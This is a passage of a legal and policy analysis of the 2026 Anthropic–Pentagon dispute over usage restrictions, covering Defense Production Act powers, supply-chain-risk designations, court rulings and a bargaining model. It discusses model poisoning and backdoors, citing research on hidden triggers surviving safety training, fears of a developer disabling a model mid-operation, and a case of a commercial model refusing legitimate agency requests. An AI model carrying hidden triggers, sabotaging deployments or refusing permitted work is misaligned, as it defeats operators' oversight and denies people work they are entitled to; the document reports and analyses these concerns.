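The developer would argue from the ordinary meaning of the words, since its policy is part of the contract every customer accepts and predates the order. The rules also forbid suppliers from imposing different terms on rated orders than on comparable unrated ones, which seems to imply that the usual terms apply to rated orders too.

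The government would reply that the phrase covers matters such as price, credit and delivery. A steelmaker may insist on its usual payment date, but it would be strange if it could refuse to supply armour plate by printing "not for use in tanks" on its invoices, because any company could then opt out of a mobilisation law the same way. This argument is strong for steel but weaker for a hosted model, because the customer is buying permission to use something, and the list of permitted uses comes close to defining what is for sale.

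The developer probably has the stronger argument on the wording alone, but its past conduct could undermine that argument. If it has waived the same restriction for another customer, the restriction no longer looks "regularly established", and enforcing it against the Pentagon looks like discrimination.

Even a consistent developer could lose the exception, because it applies only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". If Commerce issued such a directive, the dispute would be about the statute rather than the regulation, specifically whether Congress gave the president power over a contract's terms as well as its priority.

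The developer would argue that the priority power in section 101 only governs the order in which contracts are filled, and that the words "upon such conditions" belong to the separate power of allocation. It would also cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. A power to rewrite the safety rules of an entire industry would surely qualify. The government would answer that Congress used broad language on purpose, since nobody can list in advance what a war will require. It could add that Justice Kavanaugh noted in a 2025 concurrence that the Court had not applied the *West Virginia* doctrine to national security. A court could rule either way, and a judge asked to decide during a war might well let the order stand while the case continued.

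Even if the government wins all of this, the model may still refuse to select targets.

### Retraining and surrender of the weights

An order to retrain a model is harder to defend than an order for the existing one. A supplier may reject an order for "a service not performed", and a developer could say that it has never sold a version that selects targets on request. Commerce's rules let a buyer make a minor design change before production starts without placing a new order, but it would be hard to argue that removing a model's refusals is minor. Retraining also takes skilled people, and because employment contracts are exempt, those who object can resign.

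The government's case depends on how broadly a court defines the service. The developer doesn't perform it if it is defined as "building a model that selects targets", but many developers do if it is defined as "adapting models for customers", and several have made versions for the government. The statute also refers to companies "capable of" performance, not only those already doing the work. In March 2020 Trump directed his health secretary to use the Act to make General Motors accept and prioritise orders for ventilators. GM was a car company, but it was already preparing to build ventilators with an established manufacturer and did not fight the order in court. The episode is therefore better evidence of how a president will use the Act than of what the Act allows.

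The priority rules offer even less support for forcing a developer to surrender its weights. An order to use a model does not include the model itself. Suppliers may also reject an order for something they make only for their own use if they have filled no orders for it in the previous two years, which is largely true of the weights of most closed models. A developer that has sold copies of its weights would have a weaker argument for refusing.

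The government might turn to allocation instead. The eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires a company to accept and comply with every allocation order, subject to exceptions, and officials could describe the weights as "materials". Presidents have seldom used allocation since the Cold War. The main recent example is a 2020 rule that kept masks and gloves from leaving the country. Allocating time in a data centre would fit the statute fairly well, because computing capacity is scarce and one customer's use displaces another's. A copy of the weights isn't scarce in that way. Taking one would look like requisition, which Title II of the original Act authorised. Congress let Title II expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and a court would be reluctant to read the same power into Title I.

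### The two exclusion statutes

A supply chain risk designation can rest on either of two statutes.

The older of the two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252, applies only to the military and grew out of a January 2011 law meant to counter tampering with national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a similar power for all agencies, in 41 U.S.C. 4713, and a separate route to government-wide exclusion orders.

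| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The defense secretary and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Kind of risk | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions or other subversion of a system | Much the same, plus extracting data and other manipulation |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology and related products and services in general |
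| Internal steps | Joint recommendation by senior officials, based on an intelligence risk assessment; written finding | Joint recommendation by the agency's acquisition and information chiefs; written finding |
| Less drastic measures | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The agency head must find the same |
| Supplier's right to reply | None before the decision | Notice and 30 days to respond; in urgent cases the agency may act first and give notice later |
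| Notice to Congress | Required | Required, but the agency may delay it in urgent cases |
| Effect on contractors | The Pentagon may direct them to exclude the supplier from subcontracts on covered systems | The agency may direct them to exclude the supplier from subcontracts in the covered procurements |
| Court review | Ordinary suit in a district court, but no review if the secretary lawfully restricts disclosure of the reasons | Petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |

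The most important difference is that section 3252 refers to an "adversary", while section 4713 refers to "any person". Section 3252 does not define "adversary", which most naturally suggests a hostile state or someone working for one and does not clearly cover an American company negotiating a contract. Section 4713's broader wording avoids that problem. It gives the supplier a chance to respond, but its exception for urgent cases is most useful to the government in wartime, when a supplier would most want a hearing. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under the two statutes follow different routes.

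Both definitions still require something like sabotage, subversion or manipulation. A hidden instruction that made a model return false coordinates would plainly qualify. An update that silently disabled a function mid-campaign probably would too. A refusal that the developer has published in its usage policy is much harder to describe as sabotage, since the customer knows about it in advance. The government replies that a *risk* concerns what may happen. It argues that a company that objects strongly enough to refuse a contract might also change the product, and that an agency need not wait until it does.

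The requirement to consider milder measures gives a developer its best practical argument. The Pentagon could keep using a fixed version, test each update before installing it, or buy from someone else. But testing has limits. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with hidden triggers and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove them. That supports some official caution about any supplier that controls a model's training, which applies equally to the developers that signed.

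Neither statute gives an agency control over a contractor's other business. An agency could require an aircraft manufacturer to keep a designated model out of its work on a military system, but the manufacturer could still use the model to write advertisements. In practice, some contractors will drop the model everywhere because separating the two kinds of work is a nuisance.

### Seizure and the steel case

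In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over and run most of the country's steel mills. A strike was about to begin, and Truman feared it would cut off weapons for the war in Korea. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

Justice Black wrote for the Court that the president's power must come from a statute or from the Constitution, and that being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to take private property to keep production going. Justice Jackson's concurring opinion has had more influence since. He argued that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authority, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes,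 which put Truman in the weakest position.

A president who seized a developer's weights without statutory authority would face much the same legal problem as Truman did when he seized the steel mills in 1952. The Defense Production Act still contained a requisition power then, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using it. Congress has since let that power lapse, which makes it hard to argue that the president has an implied power to do the same thing. The steel was also needed for weapons during a war, which weakens the argument that a frontier model is different because it is closer to a weapon.

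The most plausible legal basis for an outright seizure is Section 18 of the Selective Service Act, a little-known provision that lets the president place compulsory orders for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. If a company refuses, he may take possession of its plant and operate it. This power doesn't expire with the Defense Production Act, and it would move the president from the weakest of Jackson's categories of presidential power towards the strongest. It still has gaps, because it covers "articles or materials", which may not include access to software, and a developer that rents its data centres may not own the plant that the government needs.

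Seizure may also be unnecessary if a copy of the model is already on a government network. Officials could keep running it after the contract ended and leave the developer to sue. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, a copyright owner whose work the government uses without permission can claim money but can't get a court order to stop the use. Whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled. A developer with no copyright would have to rely on its contract and trade secret law.

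### Compensation for what the government takes

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so a developer would very likely have a claim if the government took its model weights.

The amount the government would owe is much less certain. The Army took over an Omaha laundry during the Second World War, and in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the owner deserved payment for lost customers as well as for the building and machines. A developer would cite that case and ask for the value of its business. But a secret government copy would leave the developer free to keep selling its model, and the model would be outdated within a year anyway, so officials could argue that the loss was small.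 If the copy leaked, the company could lose most of its value.

A priority order gives the developer a smaller claim for compensation, since the government pays the normal price. The developer's other customers may lose more. When the government requisitioned a steel company's output in the First World War, another firm lost its contract to buy that steel, and in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) the Supreme Court denied that firm compensation.

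The government can't make up for a lack of legal authority by paying compensation. Truman's lawyers argued that the steel companies could recover their losses later, but the Supreme Court still stopped the seizure. Compensation also does little for a developer that objects to how the government would use its model.

### Free speech and compelled changes to a model

A developer ordered to change its model could object under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The developer could argue that the model's answers, and its own decisions about what the model should decline to answer, express its judgment roughly as a newspaper's contents express an editor's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expressive. War does not generally excuse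 compelled speech either. The Court struck down compulsory flag salutes in schools in 1943, during the Second World War.

Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI obtained a court order requiring the company to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple said that compelling it to write code was compelling it to speak. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so the court never ruled on the argument.

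The government's best precedent is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Law schools wanted to keep military recruiters off campus because they objected to the military's policy on gay service members. The Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld federal funds from universities that excluded the recruiters, reasoning that the law regulated conduct, not speech, and that nobody would mistake a recruiter's views for the school's. An analyst on a classified network is even less likely to mistake a model's targeting recommendation for the developer's opinion. Courts have also accepted that computer code can be speech while allowing the government to regulate what the code does.

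The free-speech objection therefore looks weak against an order to supply the existing model and somewhat stronger against an order to retrain it. It would be strongest if the developer's staff had to write new examples of how the model should reason about killing people, because that is clearly writing and the government would be dictating its content. Removing a filter that runs as separate software involves much less expression.

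### Indispensable and a security risk

In February, Anthropic's Amodei called the Pentagon's two threats contradictory. A priority order would treat Claude as essential to national defence, while a designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to it.

The criticism fails logically, because a customer's dependence on a supplier can itself make the supplier dangerous. For years the United States launched military satellites on rockets with Russian engines. The engines were both indispensable and a security risk, and Congress moved to phase them out after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

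The government's best answer is that the hazard lies in the supplier's continuing control over a model that commanders rely on. Compulsion would reduce that control, and exclusion would end the reliance. These are alternative remedies for one problem, and a government may threaten both before deciding which to use. The government could also consistently allow a transition period in which the military keeps using the product, since removing it overnight could do more harm than the risk itself.

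Compelling a developer and excluding it reflect different beliefs about the company. A priority order leaves the developer training the model and shipping its updates. That is tolerable if officials think the company is merely stubborn, but reckless if they think it might sabotage a classified system. The exclusion statutes require something close to a belief that sabotage is a risk. They also require a finding that no milder measure is reasonably available, which is awkward for officials who have just proposed to keep the product and change its terms. If they would have considered the company safe once it agreed to allow any lawful use, the government has to explain how that agreement would have reduced the risk of sabotage. It could argue that a company that gives up its right to object may be less likely to interfere, although a supplier planning sabotage would presumably sign too.

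## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

For about two years, the Pentagon used Claude under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. No Pentagon official recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic in that time. In 2026, those restrictions led to a presidential ban, two designations and two lawsuits. The fullest account is federal judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the Northern District of California, and neither side disputed most of the facts in it.

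### The two excluded uses

Anthropic's rules for military customers were already looser than its public ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a term allowing every lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two.

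Amodei explained Anthropic's reasons in emails to Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, that began in December. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that an official using Claude might collect more information about Americans than intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how serious a mistake would be. A better model might one day resolve the objection about weapons, but not the one about surveillance. Anthropic also gave the court a nontechnical reason, saying that giving up the limits would contradict the purpose for which its founders created it.

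The restrictions still allowed many military uses. They prohibited weapons that act on their own but allowed a model to help people choose targets. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that if Claude had played a part in the strike on the Minab school, that use would not have violated either restriction.

The Pentagon said it wanted neither of the excluded uses, and its spokesman, Sean Parnell, pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. The Pentagon objected to promising a supplier that it would avoid these uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, who wrote in April that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the Pentagon.

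Michael told the court that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. If he remembered correctly, his complaint was reasonable, since a commander under attack can't wait for a software company to answer the phone. But he also described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

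### From the ultimatum to the removal order

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24, 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", adding that other vendors had never raised them. He said nothing about Claude being unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses, and threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or compel it under the Defense Production Act if it did not.

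On February 26, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it was asking for, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" do so. He acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

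That last sentence went far beyond either exclusion statute, and government lawyers later conceded that no law authorised it. Read literally, it would have forced Amazon to choose between hosting Claude and selling cloud services to the military.

Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear arsenal, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

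The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on March 2, and Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, relying on both exclusion statutes. Anthropic received notice on March 4. Anthropic (2026) states in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive one of the two determinations until March 19, ten days after it sued.

On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael had just described Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat", so the two positions came from the same official rather than from one office negotiating and another investigating.

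The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates this order to March 5, while Bot Mutiny's summary of the D.C. Circuit's opinion dates it to March 6. On June 3 the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation, and Anthropic filed a second petition in Washington to cover that decision (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

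### The fear of a hostile supplier

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed its red lines. He added that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. These fears had some basis, since nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to be sure what it will do.

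Michael also noted that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law and spoken to the press during private negotiations, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to another software vendor. It is unclear from the record whether the executive had a moral objection, a technical concern or only a question. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

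In the lawsuit, Anthropic submitted evidence against the technical part of the memo, and the government never rebutted it. According to that evidence, a copy of Claude on a military system doesn't change, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it or switch it off. To change the model, the company has to supply a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates.

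By the summer the government had settled on "model poisoning", the possibility that Anthropic would secretly corrupt a future version of Claude. This concern is harder to dismiss, because testing can miss a well-hidden flaw. But the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque model, so the remaining difference between Anthropic and its competitors was that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic.

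The government's lawyers had one example of Claude's limits obstructing an agency. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. The incident shows that safeguards can interfere with legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence of sabotage.

### OpenAI's agreement

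OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks on February 27, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI soon published part of the text, which lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, the term that Anthropic had refused.

The published text also bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and from taking over other high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for people. The first version's surveillance terms mostly required the Pentagon to obey existing law, including the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches.

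The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract restricts autonomous weapons only where existing rules do. Pentagon policy requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force but doesn't forbid autonomous weapons, so a weapon that passed the Pentagon's own review could comply with OpenAI's contract and still breach Anthropic's policy. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later, looser policy would not loosen the agreement. That protects against future changes but still leaves the Pentagon's existing rules as the limit, whereas Anthropic wanted a prohibition that applied whatever the rules allowed.

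The gap on surveillance soon narrowed. After several days of criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the parties added language barring the intentional surveillance of Americans inside the country, including through personal data that the government buys from companies. The added language also keeps intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency from using the service unless the parties agree to a further change. Purchased data was the most obvious loophole in the first version, because the government can often lawfully buy data that it would need a warrant to seize. The word "intentional" still leaves room for a system that gathers Americans' data while looking for something else.

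OpenAI argued that its technical arrangements protected its limits better than contract language could. It would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and involve employees with security clearances. In a February 27 message to his staff, which leaked, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" and some of the public statements about it "straight up lies". He later apologised for the message's tone. OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his customer, so his criticism deserves somewhat less weight. But he had a point, because a developer that has agreed to all lawful uses can't easily set its software to block one of them.

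OpenAI's terms also cast doubt on the Pentagon's stated fear. If OpenAI described them accurately, it kept more day-to-day technical control over its models than Anthropic had over the copies of Claude already on military systems. If the Pentagon was mainly afraid of a supplier altering or withholding a model, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more, yet it accepted that arrangement within hours. OpenAI itself opposed the designation of Anthropic.

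### Judge Lin's rulings for Anthropic

On March 26, Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252, the military's exclusion statute. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, she called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and buy from another supplier. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

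The government had already narrowed its position in court. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, its lawyers said that the section 3252 designation did not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other customers. A contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told it not to. Contractors could not have known this from Hegseth's February post.

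In her final judgment of August 27, Lin asked whether Anthropic's public statements had been a substantial reason for the government's actions, and whether the government would have done the same without them. Hegseth had complained in his post of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had written that the risk increased when Anthropic began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She noted that the restrictions themselves had existed for two years without alarming anyone.

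The government responded that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had kept its refusal private. Lin rejected this, partly because the government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might tamper with a model regardless of what the contract said. If so, Anthropic's refusal to sign could not explain the designation.

Lin's argument is clever, but the chronology is less one-sided than she suggests. Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he tied the threat to the contract term. It's hard to believe he would have gone ahead if Anthropic had signed. Lin's best reply is that the dispute had been in the newspapers since January, when Amodei also published a long essay on AI and surveillance, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk before then. The refusal and the publicity probably both mattered. The evidence for retaliation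 is strongest for the government-wide ban and the boycott, because a worry about software on military networks can't explain why a housing agency should stop using Claude.

Lin's other findings depend less on motive. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government acted, although it could easily have corrected the mistake about backdoors. She held that a supplier does not become an "adversary" under section 3252 by openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had said no milder measure was available but had not discussed any. Pentagon rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written it.

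She also pointed out that in April White House officials went on to discuss working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and that the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use it. A government that suspected Anthropic of sabotage would be unlikely to seek its help in securing critical software.

At the July 30 hearing, Lin asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, live coverage).

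Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against several agencies that had taken no final action. The government was expected to appeal when Weinger (2026) reported the judgment in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

### The D.C. Circuit and Judge Henderson's dissent

A month later Anthropic lost in Washington, where it was challenging the designation under section 4713, the statute that covers all federal agencies. Anthropic had many supporters in the case, including retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The government had one supporting brief. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion of September 25, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. All three had refused to suspend the designation in April.

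The main question was whether a supplier can be a supply chain risk without intending harm. Section 4713 lists sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, extracting data, and acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that these are things enemies do.

Katsas defined "manipulate" as to skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" as to decline to grant or allow, as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Neither definition requires a bad motive. What matters, he wrote, is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic and dislikes the ruling, but it reports the reasoning clearly.

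The statute's text gives Katsas some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item on the list, which suggests that it did not mean to require malice for the others. An operation also fails just as badly when the product that stops working comes from a well-meaning supplier. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-constrained models shutting down unexpectedly, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On the evidence before Lin, Anthropic could not shut down a deployed copy, so the danger would have to come from refusals trained into Claude or from a later version.

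Henderson thought the majority's reading made the statute's words meaningless. She read the statute as a response to "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had deceived nobody, since its restrictions were in its contracts. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable would be a certain threat, not just a risk.

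This is a serious problem for the majority, because every software company skilfully controls its product and nearly every licence forbids some uses. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. Henderson seems to have the better argument, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and readers normally take such a phrase to mean similar acts. An agency head must still find an exclusion necessary, but judges who defer on national security, as this majority did, will rarely second-guess that finding.

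The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, holding that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, not from its speech (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

### How both rulings can stand

The statutory rulings are fairly easy to reconcile. Only section 3252 requires an "adversary", so section 4713 can cover a company that openly refuses a contract term even if section 3252 does not. The two sections also have different procedures, and the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the Pentagon had properly used section 4713's exception for urgent cases. Lin also considered the president's order and Hegseth's boycott, which were not before the D.C. Circuit.

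In practice, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. Civilian agencies may buy Claude, and a defence contractor may use it for the rest of its business.

The free-speech rulings are harder to reconcile because the judges disagreed about why Hegseth made the two designations, which he issued on the same day after the same dispute. The courts were technically judging different actions, and the Constitution gives the government more freedom when it chooses a supplier than when it punishes a critic. The D.C. Circuit's view does not bind Lin, whose decisions are appealed to the Ninth Circuit. If that court upheld her, the Supreme Court would have a good reason to take the case.

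On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's. The court had not ruled on the petition by November 20. Morse based his prediction of a rehearing on three major disputes since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. Three cases is a small sample, and appeals courts grant few such petitions, but a divided panel and a conflicting judgment improve the odds.

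### What refusal cost

The direct loss was the July 2025 contract, worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic also lost military work that came through other companies. In September, Michael estimated that about a tenth of the Pentagon's classified work still had to move off Anthropic's products, and by early October the Pentagon was telling the BBC that it had stopped using them altogether. It therefore seems to have missed its own 180-day deadline at the start of September, at least slightly. A favourable ruling would not reverse Anthropic's losses, because Lin's judgment doesn't oblige the Pentagon to buy anything.

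More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it, but few actual departures appear in the court record. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its nonmilitary work with the Food and Drug Administration. 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., dropped a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Its ties to the president's family gave it unusual reasons to stay away, so its decision is weak evidence of how investors in general reacted.

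Anthropic told Lin that if the government's measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. It made this forecast in a lawsuit where it needed to show serious harm. The forecast was never properly tested, because Lin suspended the wider ban and boycott after only four weeks.

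Meanwhile, Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion for July to September, from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its November 2 securities filing, described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the designation, and about 47% in the third. Those rates imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. By the summer, Anthropic's daily revenue was nearly equal to the total value of its Pentagon contract.

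The government cited Anthropic's growth to argue that the designation had done no real damage. Lin gave this little weight, because the growth came after her injunction had removed most of the pressure. She was right, and the growth figures are hard to interpret for other reasons too. Demand for AI was rising so quickly that a quarterly increase of nearly $7 billion could hide a loss of $1 billion. The publicity may have attracted some customers while repelling others. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but that could reflect a shortage of computing capacity, stronger competitors or the difficulty of repeating a 144% rise. Separately from the designation, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models for the last weeks of June, which would have reduced second-quarter sales.

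The designation's effect on Anthropic's revenue is hard to isolate because no other company is similar enough to show what Anthropic would have earned without it. Even OpenAI is a poor comparison, because it gained the business that Anthropic lost. Monthly sales to defence contractors would be more informative than total revenue. The totals do show that a frontier developer could lose the Pentagon as a customer and still grow several times over in the same year, at least while a court was blocking the harsher penalties.

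## Why a developer would seek the state's protection

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26, 2026, and lost a customer. OpenAI signed its own agreement the next day. The companies have different leaders and principles, but any developer in their position would also have had to weigh the contract, the threatened penalty and the government's goodwill. A simple bargaining model shows how these factors combine and why a fairly weak threat can be enough to make a developer agree.

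### The bargaining model

Suppose a government offers a developer a contract with an any-lawful-use term. Let R be the revenue from the contract, C the cost to the developer of accepting the terms, including lost customers, staff resignations and harm to its reputation, and S the value of any state protection that comes with the deal. If the developer refuses, the government may impose a penalty, such as a supply chain risk designation. Let P be the developer's loss if that penalty stands after any lawsuit, and q the probability that it does.

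Accepting is worth R − C + S to the developer, and refusing is worth −qP on average. The developer therefore accepts when

R − C + S ≥ −qP, or equivalently q ≥ (C − R − S) / P.

Let R be $0.2 billion, the ceiling of each July 2025 contract, and suppose, for illustration, that C is $1 billion and P is $10 billion. Without protection, the deal has a net cost of $0.8 billion for the developer, so it accepts once q reaches 8%. If the government adds protection worth $0.5 billion, the net cost falls to $0.3 billion and the developer accepts once q reaches 3%.

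These thresholds are low because the penalty is much larger than the other amounts. A government with a poor legal case can still get its way if the developer thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of losing in court. However, without protection, doubling C raises the threshold to 18%, and halving P raises it to 16%. R is revenue, not profit, so it overstates the contract's value, and the formula ignores the harm a penalty does before a court overturns it.

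The threat works only if accepting makes the developer safer, so a developer has little reason to accept if the government punishes its partners as readily as its critics. Accepting has to reduce the risk of a penalty by at least eight percentage points. If there were a 5% chance that the government would penalise the developer after some later quarrel even if it accepted, the developer would need to put the risk from refusing at 13% or more before it accepted.

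One can infer little about a developer's motives from the fact that it signed a contract. If C is less than R, the developer accepts without any threat or protection, because the contract is good business. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and found that the industry considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting process. The study came three years before the ultimatum to Anthropic, and most companies in the industry were far from the frontier, but it suggests that many firms would sign without pressure.

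Refusal is more informative. If Anthropic had expected a 50% chance of losing $10 billion by refusing, and no protection in return for signing, it would have refused only if it put the cost of accepting above $5.2 billion. Either it valued its two restrictions very highly or it thought the danger was much smaller. Amodei's stated reasons suggest that it valued the restrictions highly, although people who refuse on principle don't usually work out a price.

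### When a rival may accept first

A developer also has to consider what its competitors will do. In the table below, two developers each choose whether to accept the government's terms. Each cell lists Developer A's result first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A accepts | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developers A and B both refuse the government's terms, the government has to negotiate, and both keep their usage policies. If only A accepts, A gets the contracts and the government's favour, while B loses the business and may face a penalty. If both accept, they share the business, give up their restrictions and gain no advantage over each other.

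A does better by accepting, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B refuses, and 1 instead of 0 if B accepts. B faces the same choice, so both accept and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had refused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The government doesn't need to threaten both companies equally, since much of the pressure on each to accept comes from its fear of the other.

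The two developers can both keep refusing if they face this choice repeatedly. Suppose they face it every year, and each refuses until the other accepts, then accepts forever. A developer that accepts first gains 1 this year and loses 2 in every later year. Both can keep refusing if each values next year's results at least a third as much as this year's. That condition is easy to meet, but classified contracts make it hard to see whether a rival has accepted, and an open agreement to refuse could violate antitrust law. Joint refusal is even harder with more developers, because the government may need only one of them to accept.

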